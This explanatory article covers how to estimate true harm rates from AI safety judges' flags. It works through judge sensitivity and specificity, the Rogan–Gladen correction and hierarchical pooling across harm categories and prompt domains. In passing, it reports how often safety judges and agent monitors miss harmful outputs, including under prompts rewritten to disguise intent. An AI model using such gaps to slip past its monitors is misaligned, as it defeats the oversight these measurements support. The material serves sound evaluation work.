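# Hierarchical models for pooling AI judge accuracy across harm categories and prompt domains

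## What is a corrected harm rate, and which judge error rates does it need?

An AI judge is a language model or classifier that reads another model's outputs and marks each one as harmful or harmless. Developers and government testers use them because a safety evaluation can involve far more outputs than people could read. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges as a common way to evaluate safety, alongside purpose-built classifiers such as Llama Guard. OpenAI, for example, used language-model graders in October 2025 to check the outputs of two versions of GPT-5 against its content policies.

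AI judges miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. The number of flags is therefore a poor count of harmful outputs, but we can correct it if we know how often the judge makes each kind of error. These error rates are hard to measure because they differ between kinds of harm and kinds of prompt, and experts rarely label enough outputs to measure them separately for every combination. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates the error rates for all the combinations together, so the estimates for a combination with few labels also use labels from the others.

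### An evaluation with twelve cells

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot for four categories of harm (self-harm, violence, fraud and breaches of privacy) using prompts from three domains (medical questions, financial questions and everyday conversation). Each combination of harm category and prompt domain, such as self-harm content in medical questions, is a cell, which makes twelve cells. The chatbot produces 10,000 outputs in each cell, and the judge marks all of them. Real evaluations have a similar layout. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two models on five harm categories in ten languages, using both a language-model judge and human annotators.

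The developer wants each cell's harm rate, π, which is the true share of its outputs that are harmful. The judge provides only the flag rate, p, which is the share it flags as harmful. The judge's sensitivity and specificity connect the two rates. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of truly harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged, so 1 − Sp is its false positive rate.

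A harm rate applies only to a particular set of outputs. OpenAI warns in its safety report for GPT-5.6 that its benchmark conversations are deliberately difficult and their error rates do not represent average traffic. A chatbot can have a harm rate of 20% on prompts that testers chose for their difficulty and a tiny fraction of that in ordinary use.

Estimates of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) come from expert labels, which are a qualified person's verdicts on a sample of outputs that the judge has also marked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Se is estimated as the share of outputs labelled harmful by experts that the judge flagged, and Sp as the share of those labelled harmless that it did not flag. In a typical check, reported in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled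 200 responses, 112 as unsafe and 88 as safe. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 13 of the unsafe responses and flagged one safe response, giving a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99%.

The correction and all the calculations below assume that expert labels are correct, which is a simplification. Vij and colleagues saw annotators change their judgments when shown the same prompt again, and in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges, two annotators disagreed on 29 of 200 responses. A corrected harm rate therefore estimates the share of outputs that the experts would have called harmful if they had read every one.

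### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Flags have two sources. A share π of the outputs is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of these. The remaining 1 − π is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives the flag rate:

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything that contains π gives

p = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

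and solving for π gives the corrected harm rate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this adjustment for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. The version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) is easier to read. It subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate, then divides by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The numerator is how far the flag rate exceeds what it would be if every output were harmless, and the denominator is how much more often the judge flags a harmful output than a harmless one.

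Take the cell for self-harm content in medical questions. The judge flags 6% of the outputs, and suppose its sensitivity there is 0.85 and its specificity 0.97. Then π = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.82, or 3.7%. In counts, the 10,000 outputs divide like this:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 311 | 55 | 366 |
| Truly harmless | 289 | 9,345 | 9,634 |
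| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 97% of harmless outputs, but there are so many harmless outputs that almost half of the flags are false alarms.

The uncorrected flag rate overstates harm when the true harm rate is below a crossover point and understates it when the true rate is above that point. Lee and colleagues derive the crossover, which in the notation used here is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), or 16.7% for the judge in the example. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* infers from the 13 misses and the single false alarm that its reported harm rates are mild underestimates. Those error rates put the crossover at about 9%, so the inference holds for benchmarks that elicit a lot of harm, but in a cell with a harm rate of 2% the same judge would flag about 2.9% of outputs.

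Sensitivity and specificity are also the right quantities to carry from one set of outputs to another. Each describes the judge's behaviour given the true status of an output, so neither changes merely because harm becomes more common. The share of flags that are correct does change with the harm rate. It is 52% in the table above and would be 88% with the same judge if the harm rate were 20%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of outputs shifts, provided that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an output is truly harmful. This condition fails if some harmful outputs are harder for the judge to recognise than others and the harder ones are concentrated in particular cells.

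### When the answer is impossible

Suppose another cell has a flag rate of 2%, and the developer still uses a specificity of 0.97. The formula gives (0.02 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.82, which is −1.2%. The result is negative because a judge that flags 3% of harmless outputs would flag 3% of a cell with no harm in it, and this cell's flag rate is lower than that. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, call such an estimate "meaninglessly negative". A flag rate above the sensitivity produces a harm rate above 100%.

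Some evaluators replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for an AI classifier with a specificity of 0.968 whenever its flag rate falls below 3.2%. This hides a useful warning, because an impossible result means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed flag rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. With 10,000 outputs, chance is very unlikely to turn an expected flag rate of 3% into an observed 2%, so the specificity in this cell must be about 0.98 or higher. The developer learns this without labeling any of the cell's outputs. Gelman and Carpenter avoid negative values by estimating the true rate, sensitivity and specificity jointly and restricting each to between 0 and 1.

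The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, can also cause problems, because any error in the numerator is divided by it. This quantity, called Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, whose flag rate carries no information about harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of only 0.094 for one judge on one model's answers to biology questions. At that value, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the corrected rate by more than ten percentage points.

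Correction cannot recover the true harm rate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one case it flagged nothing, and a flag rate of zero gives a corrected rate of at most zero, however many defects there are.

### Why labels run out by cell

The flag rate is easy to measure because running the judge on more outputs costs little, but measuring the error rates requires expert labels. Suppose the developer can afford 480 expert labels, or 40 per cell, and randomly selects the outputs to label.

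In a cell with a harm rate of 2%, a random sample of 40 labeled outputs contains 0.8 harmful ones on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.98^40, or 45%, and in that case sensitivity can't be estimated from the cell's labels. There is a 36% chance that it contains exactly one, which makes the estimate either 0% or 100%. A well-trained model's harm rate may be even lower than 2%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs are in many cases rare for a model considered safe, but would still occur at the scale of deployment.

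Collecting 50 harmful outputs per cell by random labelling would take about 2,500 labels per cell, or 30,000 for the grid, and would still leave a margin of roughly ten percentage points either side of a sensitivity of 0.85. Experts could find harmful outputs faster by labelling only what the judge flagged, but they would then miss the harmful outputs that the judge missed, which are needed to estimate sensitivity. Careful studies can also have few harmful examples. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses in a band of borderline cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to nearly 100%.

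Specificity looks safer, because some 39 of the 40 labels fall on harmless outputs. It isn't safe enough. Stay with the 2% cell, where a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 4.6% of outputs, and suppose the developer somehow knows the sensitivity exactly. How the corrected harm rate comes out then depends on how many of the 39 harmless outputs the judge happens to have flagged:

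| False alarms among 39 harmless labels | Chance | Corrected harm rate (truth: 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5.5% |
| One | 37% | 2.5% |
| Two or more | 33% | below zero |

One output more or less decides whether the cell looks alarming or impossible.

Published corrections have the same problem. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an AI judge to decide whether titles that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. Only three of the labelled film titles were absent, so one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from just those three. Three of the four corrected rates for films were negative, and Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, using a specificity estimated from 32 uninfected people. The standard error of the corrected prevalence is 3.7 percentage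 points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small sample used to estimate specificity.

Several hundred labels may not be enough when the harm rate is very low. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The test had been wrong on only 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, but the 95% interval for the true infection rate still ran from 0 to 1.8%, mainly because the test's specificity was still uncertain.

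### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

The developer has to decide how much to let labels from one cell influence the estimates for another. No pooling means estimating each cell's error rates from that cell's labels alone. This assumes nothing about how the cells resemble each other, but the estimates are noisy, as just described. The noise also exaggerates the differences between cells, because luck partly determines which cells look best and worst. Bob Carpenter's 2016 tutorial for the statistical software Stan illustrates this with batting records from the 1970 baseball season. After 45 attempts each, Roberto Clemente had hit safely 40% of the time and Thurman Munson 18%. Over the rest of the season, their rates were 35% and 32%.

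Complete pooling assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in all twelve cells, and estimates both from all 480 labels. The specificity estimate now uses about 470 harmless outputs and is fairly precise. If every cell has a harm rate of 2%, the sensitivity estimate uses only about ten harmful outputs, which is still better than none. But the corrected rates are biased wherever the judge's accuracy differs between cells. In an example where the shared estimates are 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.97 for specificity, a medical cell has a harm rate of 2%. If the judge's specificity on medical questions is really 0.95, the cell's corrected rate is 4.4%. If instead its specificity matches the shared estimate but its sensitivity is 0.50, the corrected rate is 1.1%, which misses nearly half of the harm. Running the judge on more outputs narrows the interval around the corrected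 rate but doesn't reduce either error.

Fiedler describes a test on biology questions in which two models shared one set of judge error rates. The corrected comparison ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence, because the judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's.

Partial pooling lies between these extremes, and hierarchical models are the standard way to do it. Each cell keeps its own sensitivity and specificity, but the model pulls these estimates towards the judge's rates in the other cells, more strongly where the cell has few relevant labels. The pull is also stronger when the judge's error rates look similar across the well-labelled cells, and weaker when they vary widely. Partial pooling leaves some bias in cells that are unlike the others but makes the estimates for the remaining cells much less noisy.

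## How much does judge accuracy vary between harm categories and prompt domains?

Partial pooling helps most when a judge's error rates are similar from cell to cell, so a developer needs to know how much they differ. Few studies measure this directly. Many evaluators check their judge on a few hundred outputs and publish a single overall figure. The 2026 measurements range from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 50 percentage points, and several samples are too small to distinguish a real difference from chance.

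### One judge in five harm domains

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures by harm domain. It reports how well commercial chatbots withstand adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. The judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score how far each response complied with the harmful request, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. It flagged a response only if all three scores were high enough. Five members of the red team at FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the test, labelled 600 responses. They were not specialists in the five harm domains. When two of them labelled the same responses, they generally agreed.

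| Domain | Harmless responses flagged | False positive rate (95% interval) | Harmful responses missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 | 1.2% (0.2–6.4) | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) |
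| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 | 2.2% (0.6–7.7) | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) |
| All five | 8 of 354 | 2.3% (1.1–4.4) | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7–29.3) |

The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, so the judge's overall sensitivity was 76.4% and its specificity 97.7%.

If the differences between the rows are real, they greatly affect the corrected harm rate. Suppose the judge flags 6% of the outputs in a cell. The corrected rate is 5.0% using the overall error rates and 9.0% using biology's. Using chemistry's error rates gives −2.1%, which is impossible.

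### Which of these differences exceed sampling noise?

The miss rates in the table have a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points across the five domains. If the judge's true miss rate were 23.6% in every domain, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.1 points in samples this small.

The judge missed a third of the harmful responses in biology and about a ninth in cyber, the widest gap between any two of the five domains. A chi-squared test, which compares all the domains at once, gives only weak evidence that the judge's sensitivity varies, because differences this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if it were equally sensitive everywhere. Comparing biology and cyber alone makes the evidence look stronger, since a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred samples. However, that comparison ignores that they are the highest and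 lowest of five, and the extremes of any five samples tend to be far apart.

The data from Timm and colleagues are also weak evidence that the differences are small, because they include only 42 to 60 labelled harmful outputs per domain. An evaluator needs about 250 in each of two domains to have an 80% chance of telling a sensitivity of 75% from one of 85%.

The false positives look less like chance, since chemistry supplied 19% of the harmless responses but five of the eight false positives. If false positives fell at random, five or more would be in chemistry about 0.7% of the time, or roughly 3% after allowing for a similar cluster in any of the five domains. The judge's specificity is probably lower in chemistry, though the evidence is only five responses. One possible reason is that the chemistry requests were more ambiguous. Outside experts gave mixed ratings when asked whether the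 technical requests in chemistry and explosives were clearly aimed at misuse. But the judge flagged only one of 85 harmless responses about explosives, so ambiguity can't be the full explanation.

The way Timm and colleagues chose the responses also affects the rates. All the responses labeled harmful came from two of the four chatbots, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the sample contains roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses from these two. If the judge flags far fewer than half of all their responses, the sample includes too few of its misses. For example, if it flags a quarter, the miss rate calculated from the same labels would be about 47% rather than 24%. The distortion can also differ between domains because flag rates differ.

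In a second round of labelling, reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed. They sided with the judge on 18, which cut the overall miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and labeller agreed, so the review could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

The judge's sensitivity hardly varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. It missed 21 of 85 harmful responses from Gemini (25%) and 37 of 161 from Grok (23%). The other two chatbots, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no harmful responses in the final labels, so the sample provides no estimate of the judge's sensitivity for them.

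### Error rates that do not fit the benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report much higher error rates for the combined language-model judges that the industry consortium MLCommons uses to score responses to adversarial prompts. On 859 human-labelled responses, the combined judges passed 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Maple and colleagues chose this set of judges partly to keep misses low, which tends to raise false alarms.

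They warn that the errors may vary by hazard, type of attack and responding system, but publish no error rates by hazard. The labelled responses would not support a reliable breakdown anyway, because they come from only 15 original requests, while the benchmark covers 11 hazards, and most of the responses have a label from only one person.

The benchmark's results imply that the false positive rate varies. The judges flagged 18.65% of the benchmark's responses to adversarial prompts. A useful judge's flag rate can't be lower than its false positive rate, so the false positive rate on the benchmark must have been at most 18.65%, about half the rate in the labelled sample. The highest flag rate for any hazard under attack was 22.66%, for intellectual property, so the false positive rate within every hazard was also below the labelled sample's rate. The two sets differ in their requests and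 responding systems, which may explain the discrepancy. Putting the published error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a harm rate of −42%.

### Differences too large for chance

Some larger tests clearly show that accuracy varies by category. *HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a classifier that guards AI agents operating computers, and tests it on 3,200 unsafe requests. The classifier caught 96.5% of requests involving malicious code, 95.1% involving dangerous operations, 69.2% involving sensitive information, and only 43.0% involving resource abuse. Even if the smallest of these groups held just 100 requests, sampling noise would explain a gap of only about ten points, and the observed gap is about 54. These figures can't serve as sensitivities in the correction because the classifier was reading requests rather than outputs. They do show that a classifier can catch 81% of unsafe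 requests overall and still miss more than half in one category.

The kind of prompt can affect judge accuracy even more than the kind of harm. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven safety classifiers on responses to Chinese prompts, some plain and some rewritten in 21 ways to disguise their intent. The reference labels came from other language models, and three experts audited samples of them, so they are a weaker standard than a full set of expert labels.

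Across 35,508 responses to rewritten prompts, the seven judges caught between 23% and 64% of the harmful ones. For two of the 21 kinds of rewriting, no judge caught more than 27% of the harmful responses, and for one of those two, none caught more than 14%. Both kinds produced hundreds of harmful responses, so noise can't explain the drop. False positives were concentrated in other kinds of rewriting, one of which had a median false positive rate of 42%, although six of the seven judges had overall rates between 3% and 12% when their "disputed" verdicts counted as safe.

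The comparison by harm category in the same study is harder to interpret, because it uses the share of verdicts that conflict with the reference labels. There are 49 combinations of judge and category, and conflict was higher on rewritten prompts than on plain ones in 45 of them. This looks like a general loss of accuracy, but the harm rate also rose, from about 2% to 20% on average. Conflict combines both kinds of error:

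conflict rate = π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

The judge Qwen3Guard caught 45% of harmful responses to rewritten prompts and flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. These rates produce conflict on 16% of responses when 20% of responses are harmful, but on about 8% when 2% are harmful. Much of the apparent deterioration could therefore come from having more harmful responses to miss. On the rewritten prompts, conflict ranged from 14% to 24% across all categories for the six judges other than PolyGuard, a modest spread compared with the differences between kinds of rewriting.

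PolyGuard's error rates differed greatly between a Chinese test and an Arabic one. On the rewritten Chinese prompts, it flagged 69% of harmless responses and 43% of harmful ones, which gives a negative Youden's J. In Arabic, by contrast, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) found in *SalamahBench* that it detected only 6.7% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe, and it flagged no more than 2% of the responses from any of three Arabic language models. The two tests also differ in their prompts and labelling rules, so language may not be the cause.

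Judges also differ widely within a single domain. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured false positive rates between 3% and 90% for 20 judge models and settings on harmless conversations with AI companions. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of these conversations. In Timm and colleagues' test, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, with different instructions, flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses. Specificity measured in one domain is a poor guide to specificity in another, even within the same model family.

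### Combinations of prompt type and responding model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) suggests that prompt type and responding model do not each have a fixed effect on judge accuracy, so an evaluator could not measure the two effects separately and add them. Schwinn and colleagues compared four judges with 6,642 human labels they had collected on responses from four open-weight models. The prompts were 100 harmful requests, put in one plain and four adversarial ways.

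The main comparison used 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of prompt type and responding model. On plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Plain requests were among the hardest to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so the effect of prompt type depended on the responding model. Because half of the responses were harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and these figures correspond to Youden's J values of −0.10 and 0.16, both too low for the correction to be useful.

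The 13-point gap is uncertain because each combination had about 137 responses on average, which makes the gap roughly twice its standard error. It is also one example from a large grid of judges, prompts and models. Accuracy also varied between semantic categories, and it varied more between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because Schwinn and colleagues chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure the gain.

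To save effort, people labelled only the audit responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removes most of the plain refusals, which are easy for judges to classify, so the accuracies are probably lower than the same judges would achieve on all responses. The audit therefore can't provide the sensitivity and specificity of a judge in ordinary use.

The paper's description of its labels also appears to contain an error. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The percentages, not the counts, are probably swapped, since the paper says that responses became rarer as the harm score rose. If so, nearly four in five of the responses flagged by StrongREJECT were harmless.

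### Differences between languages

Prompts can also be grouped by language, and some results show no clear difference in judge accuracy between languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 100 responses each in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.84, 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. At this sample size, kappa has a standard error of around 0.06, so the test detected no difference between the three languages.

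Other comparisons did find areas where judges agreed less with humans. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, found that judges matched human labels on more than 85% of responses in most languages, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Vij and colleagues found discrepancies between judge and human labels above 5% in six of ten languages. Privacy accounted for the largest share of discrepancies in English, and adversarial prompts did in the other languages where the institutes tested them. None of these figures separates misses from false alarms, so they can show where a judge needs checking but not how to correct its count.

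### When judges disagree with themselves or each other

Some researchers measure how stable a judge's verdicts are, which needs no human labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve differently worded sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The judge applied each version to the same responses from six models. The swing is the difference between the highest and lowest harm rates that the twelve versions produced:

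| Category | Requests | Swing in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 (36.0–44.4) |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 (3.3–8.5) |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 (2.9–8.2) |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 (2.5–7.3) |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 (2.1–5.4) |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 (0.0–3.8) |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |

The copyright figure is far outside the range of sampling noise. If each response is either harmful or not, the category has one true harm rate, so at least one of two estimates 39.6 points apart must be off by 19.8 points or more. This means that under at least one wording, the judge was wrong about at least about a fifth of the copyright responses. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody knows which wording that was, or whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

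The zero for harassment is much less informative. The judge flagged no harassment response under any wording, so resampling the 25 requests can only give an interval from zero to zero. The judge may have missed harmful responses under every wording, or there may have been none to catch, in which case the test can't measure its sensitivity.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges on advice and automated decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and on overt harms such as violence. On English responses, the judges' safety verdicts matched 74% of the time for regulated advice and 92% for violence. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was −0.04 for regulated advice and 0.60 for violence.

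Alpha is hard to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same. Two judges who each call 95% of responses safe at random will agree about 90% of the time, so a few disagreements can push alpha close to zero. This effect can't fully explain the six judges' lower alpha on advice, because their raw agreement was lower there too. But it complicates another of the study's comparisons, in which each judge read the same responses in six languages. Judges were less consistent on advice than on violence by alpha, wherever the study could calculate it for both, but four of the six were more consistent on advice by raw agreement.

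### Why disagreement is not error

Two judges can disagree because one has misread a response or because they have different standards for what is unsafe. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges were more lenient. Whether Haiku was wrong depends on the developer's policy, so it can't be determined from the verdicts alone.

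In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that departed from the usual ones, and found that the judges largely kept to their own safety boundaries. Lack of knowledge was a separate problem. When prompts contained slang or events from after mid-2024, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by 0.06. Explanations can therefore correct some errors, but a judge with a fixed boundary may keep applying it despite contrary instructions.

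For the correction, the distinction matters less once expert labels exist, because a judge with a stricter boundary than the experts has low specificity and a more lenient one has low sensitivity. Differences in boundary may also make error rates vary between cells, since a judge's boundary can match the experts' for violence but not for financial advice.

How much judges agree on a request is not a reliable guide to their accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues found several requests on which their judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

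## How does a hierarchical model pool sensitivity and specificity across cells?

A judge's accuracy can differ between cells by more than a developer can safely ignore, but a few labels per cell are too few to measure the differences. A hierarchical model addresses this with two levels. The lower level relates each cell's counts to that cell's sensitivity, specificity and harm rate. The upper level treats the twelve sensitivities as draws from one distribution and the twelve specificities as draws from another. Gelman and Carpenter set out this structure for coronavirus antibody tests, and it needs only small changes to fit an AI judge.

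### The model line by line

Suppose experts label a random sample of outputs in every cell. In cell j they find h outputs harmful, of which the judge flagged x, and g outputs harmless, of which it left u unflagged. The judge also flags f of the N outputs that no expert has read. Three lines connect these counts to the rates:

xⱼ ~ Binomial(hⱼ, Seⱼ)

uⱼ ~ Binomial(gⱼ, Spⱼ)

fⱼ ~ Binomial(Nⱼ, pⱼ), where pⱼ = πⱼ·Seⱼ + (1 − πⱼ)(1 − Spⱼ)

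The symbol ~ means "follows this distribution". A binomial distribution describes the number of heads in a fixed number of coin tosses, so the first line treats each harmful output as a toss that comes up "flagged" with probability Se. For a single cell, the first two lines give the usual estimates that Chen and colleagues describe. The third line contains the same equation as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It covers only the unlabelled outputs because the other lines already include the labelled ones, and counting those twice would make the results look too certain.

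When experts label a random sample, the model has a fourth line, hⱼ ~ Binomial(hⱼ + gⱼ, πⱼ), because the share they find harmful estimates the harm rate.

Nothing so far links one cell to another. The upper level does that:

logit(Seⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

logit(Spⱼ) ~ Normal(μ′, σ′)

The logit of a rate r is ln(r / (1 − r)). It maps rates between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a normal distribution on the logit scale never produces an impossible rate. In each of the two normal distributions, the mean, μ, sets the rate of a typical cell, and the standard deviation, σ, is the between-cell spread. Gelman and Carpenter note that if a typical sensitivity is 0.8 and the spread is 1 on the logit scale, about two thirds of sensitivities lie between 0.60 and 0.92. Pooling is complete when the spread is zero and weakens as the spread grows, until an unlimited spread gives no pooling.

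They also note that the logit may not suit a test whose specificity can be exactly 1. An AI judge's specificity could come close to 1 in a cell where no harmless content resembles harmful content.

The means and spreads are also unknown, so they need their own prior distributions, called hyperpriors. The choice of hyperpriors can matter a great deal when there are only a few cells. Each harm rate also needs a prior, and Gelman and Carpenter used a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

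Drawing every cell's error rate from the same distribution assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the labels, there is no reason to expect a higher error rate in one cell than in another. A developer who already suspects that the judge struggles with medical questions has such a reason, and would need to add a predictor for the medical domain.

### What a "study" corresponds to

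Gelman and Carpenter's model pools studies instead of cells. Thirteen studies measured specificity by testing samples known to be free of antibodies, and three measured sensitivity by testing samples known to contain them. The specificity results differed by more than a constant error rate could explain, so adding them together would have been wrong. Gelman and Carpenter treated the Santa Clara survey as another study, of people whose antibody status was unknown.

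A study there corresponds to a cell here, and the survey corresponds to a cell with no expert labels. The survey's sensitivity had to be estimated almost entirely from the three other studies.

Gelman and Carpenter wanted the infection rate at one site, but the developer wants twelve harm rates, so the model for the judge has a separate π and flag count for each cell. Gelman and Carpenter's sensitivity and specificity data also came from separate studies, so they could not tell whether the two rates rise and fall together. Expert labels from one cell can provide data on both rates.

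A program such as Stan fits all the lines at once. It generates thousands of draws, each a complete set of values for the twelve sensitivities, specificities and harm rates and for the two pools. Values that agree better with the data and the priors appear more often. The middle 95% of the draws for one cell's π gives an interval for its harm rate, without a separate correction step.

### The pool weight

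A simpler version of the model replaces the normal distributions with beta distributions, which makes the pooling easy to calculate by hand. A beta distribution covers rates between 0 and 1, and its two parameters behave like counts of successes and failures. The examples from here on use these two pools:

| | Pool | Mean | Pool strength κ | Range containing 95% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Beta(17, 3) | 0.85 | 20 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
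| Specificity | Beta(97, 3) | 0.97 | 100 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The pool strength, κ, is the sum of the two parameters. Suppose experts find n harmful outputs in a cell and the judge flagged x of them. The flagged ones add to the first parameter and the missed ones to the second, so the cell's sensitivity now has the distribution Beta(17 + x, 3 + n − x). The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both:

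estimated Se = (17 + x) / (20 + n)

Since 17 is 20 × 0.85, we can split this into two parts:

estimated Se = [20 / (20 + n)] × 0.85 + [n / (20 + n)] × (x / n)

The estimate is a weighted average of the pool's mean and the share of harmful outputs that the judge flagged in this cell. For any beta pool, the weight on the pool's mean, called the pool weight, is κ / (κ + n), where n is the number of outputs in the cell that experts labelled harmful (for sensitivity) or harmless (for specificity).

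| Relevant labels in the cell | Pool weight for sensitivity (κ = 20) | Pool weight for specificity (κ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 39 | 34% | 72% |
| 100 | 17% | 50% |
| 400 | 5% | 20% |

If experts find one harmful output and 39 harmless ones in the cell with a harm rate of 2% and 40 random labels, the pool weight is 95% for sensitivity and 72% for specificity. Because harmful labels are scarce, the sensitivity estimate depends more on its pool than the specificity estimate does, even though the specificity pool is five times as strong.

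Pooling makes the specificity estimate much steadier. The estimate from the cell's own labels is 100% if the judge flagged none of the 39 harmless outputs, 97.4% if it flagged one and 94.9% if it flagged two. With pooling, the three estimates are 97.8%, 97.1% and 96.4%, so one extra false alarm moves the estimate by 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.6.

In a hierarchical model, the pool strength κ measures how similar the cells are, not how many labels they supplied. Suppose κ is 20 and the other eleven cells have 10,000 harmful labels between them. The developer would know the pool's distribution almost exactly, but it would still count as only 20 labels in the twelfth cell, because that cell's sensitivity could still be anywhere within that distribution. By contrast, Kline, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Ohio*, turned the manufacturers' validation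 results for each antibody test directly into beta priors, such as Beta(109, 13) for one test's sensitivity, which is equivalent to 122 samples. That treats a validation sample as just as informative as one from the survey itself.

Sensitivity and specificity have almost the same spread on the logit scale, about 0.65, even though their κ values are very different. Specificity has the higher κ because rates close to 1 have less room to vary. An increase of 0.65 on the logit scale raises a sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.92, but raises a specificity of 0.97 only to 0.98.

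These calculations treat the pools as fixed. The full model estimates them from the labels, so the pool weight varies between draws, and the intervals are wider because they include the uncertainty about the pools. The logit-normal version has no exact formula for the weight but behaves similarly.

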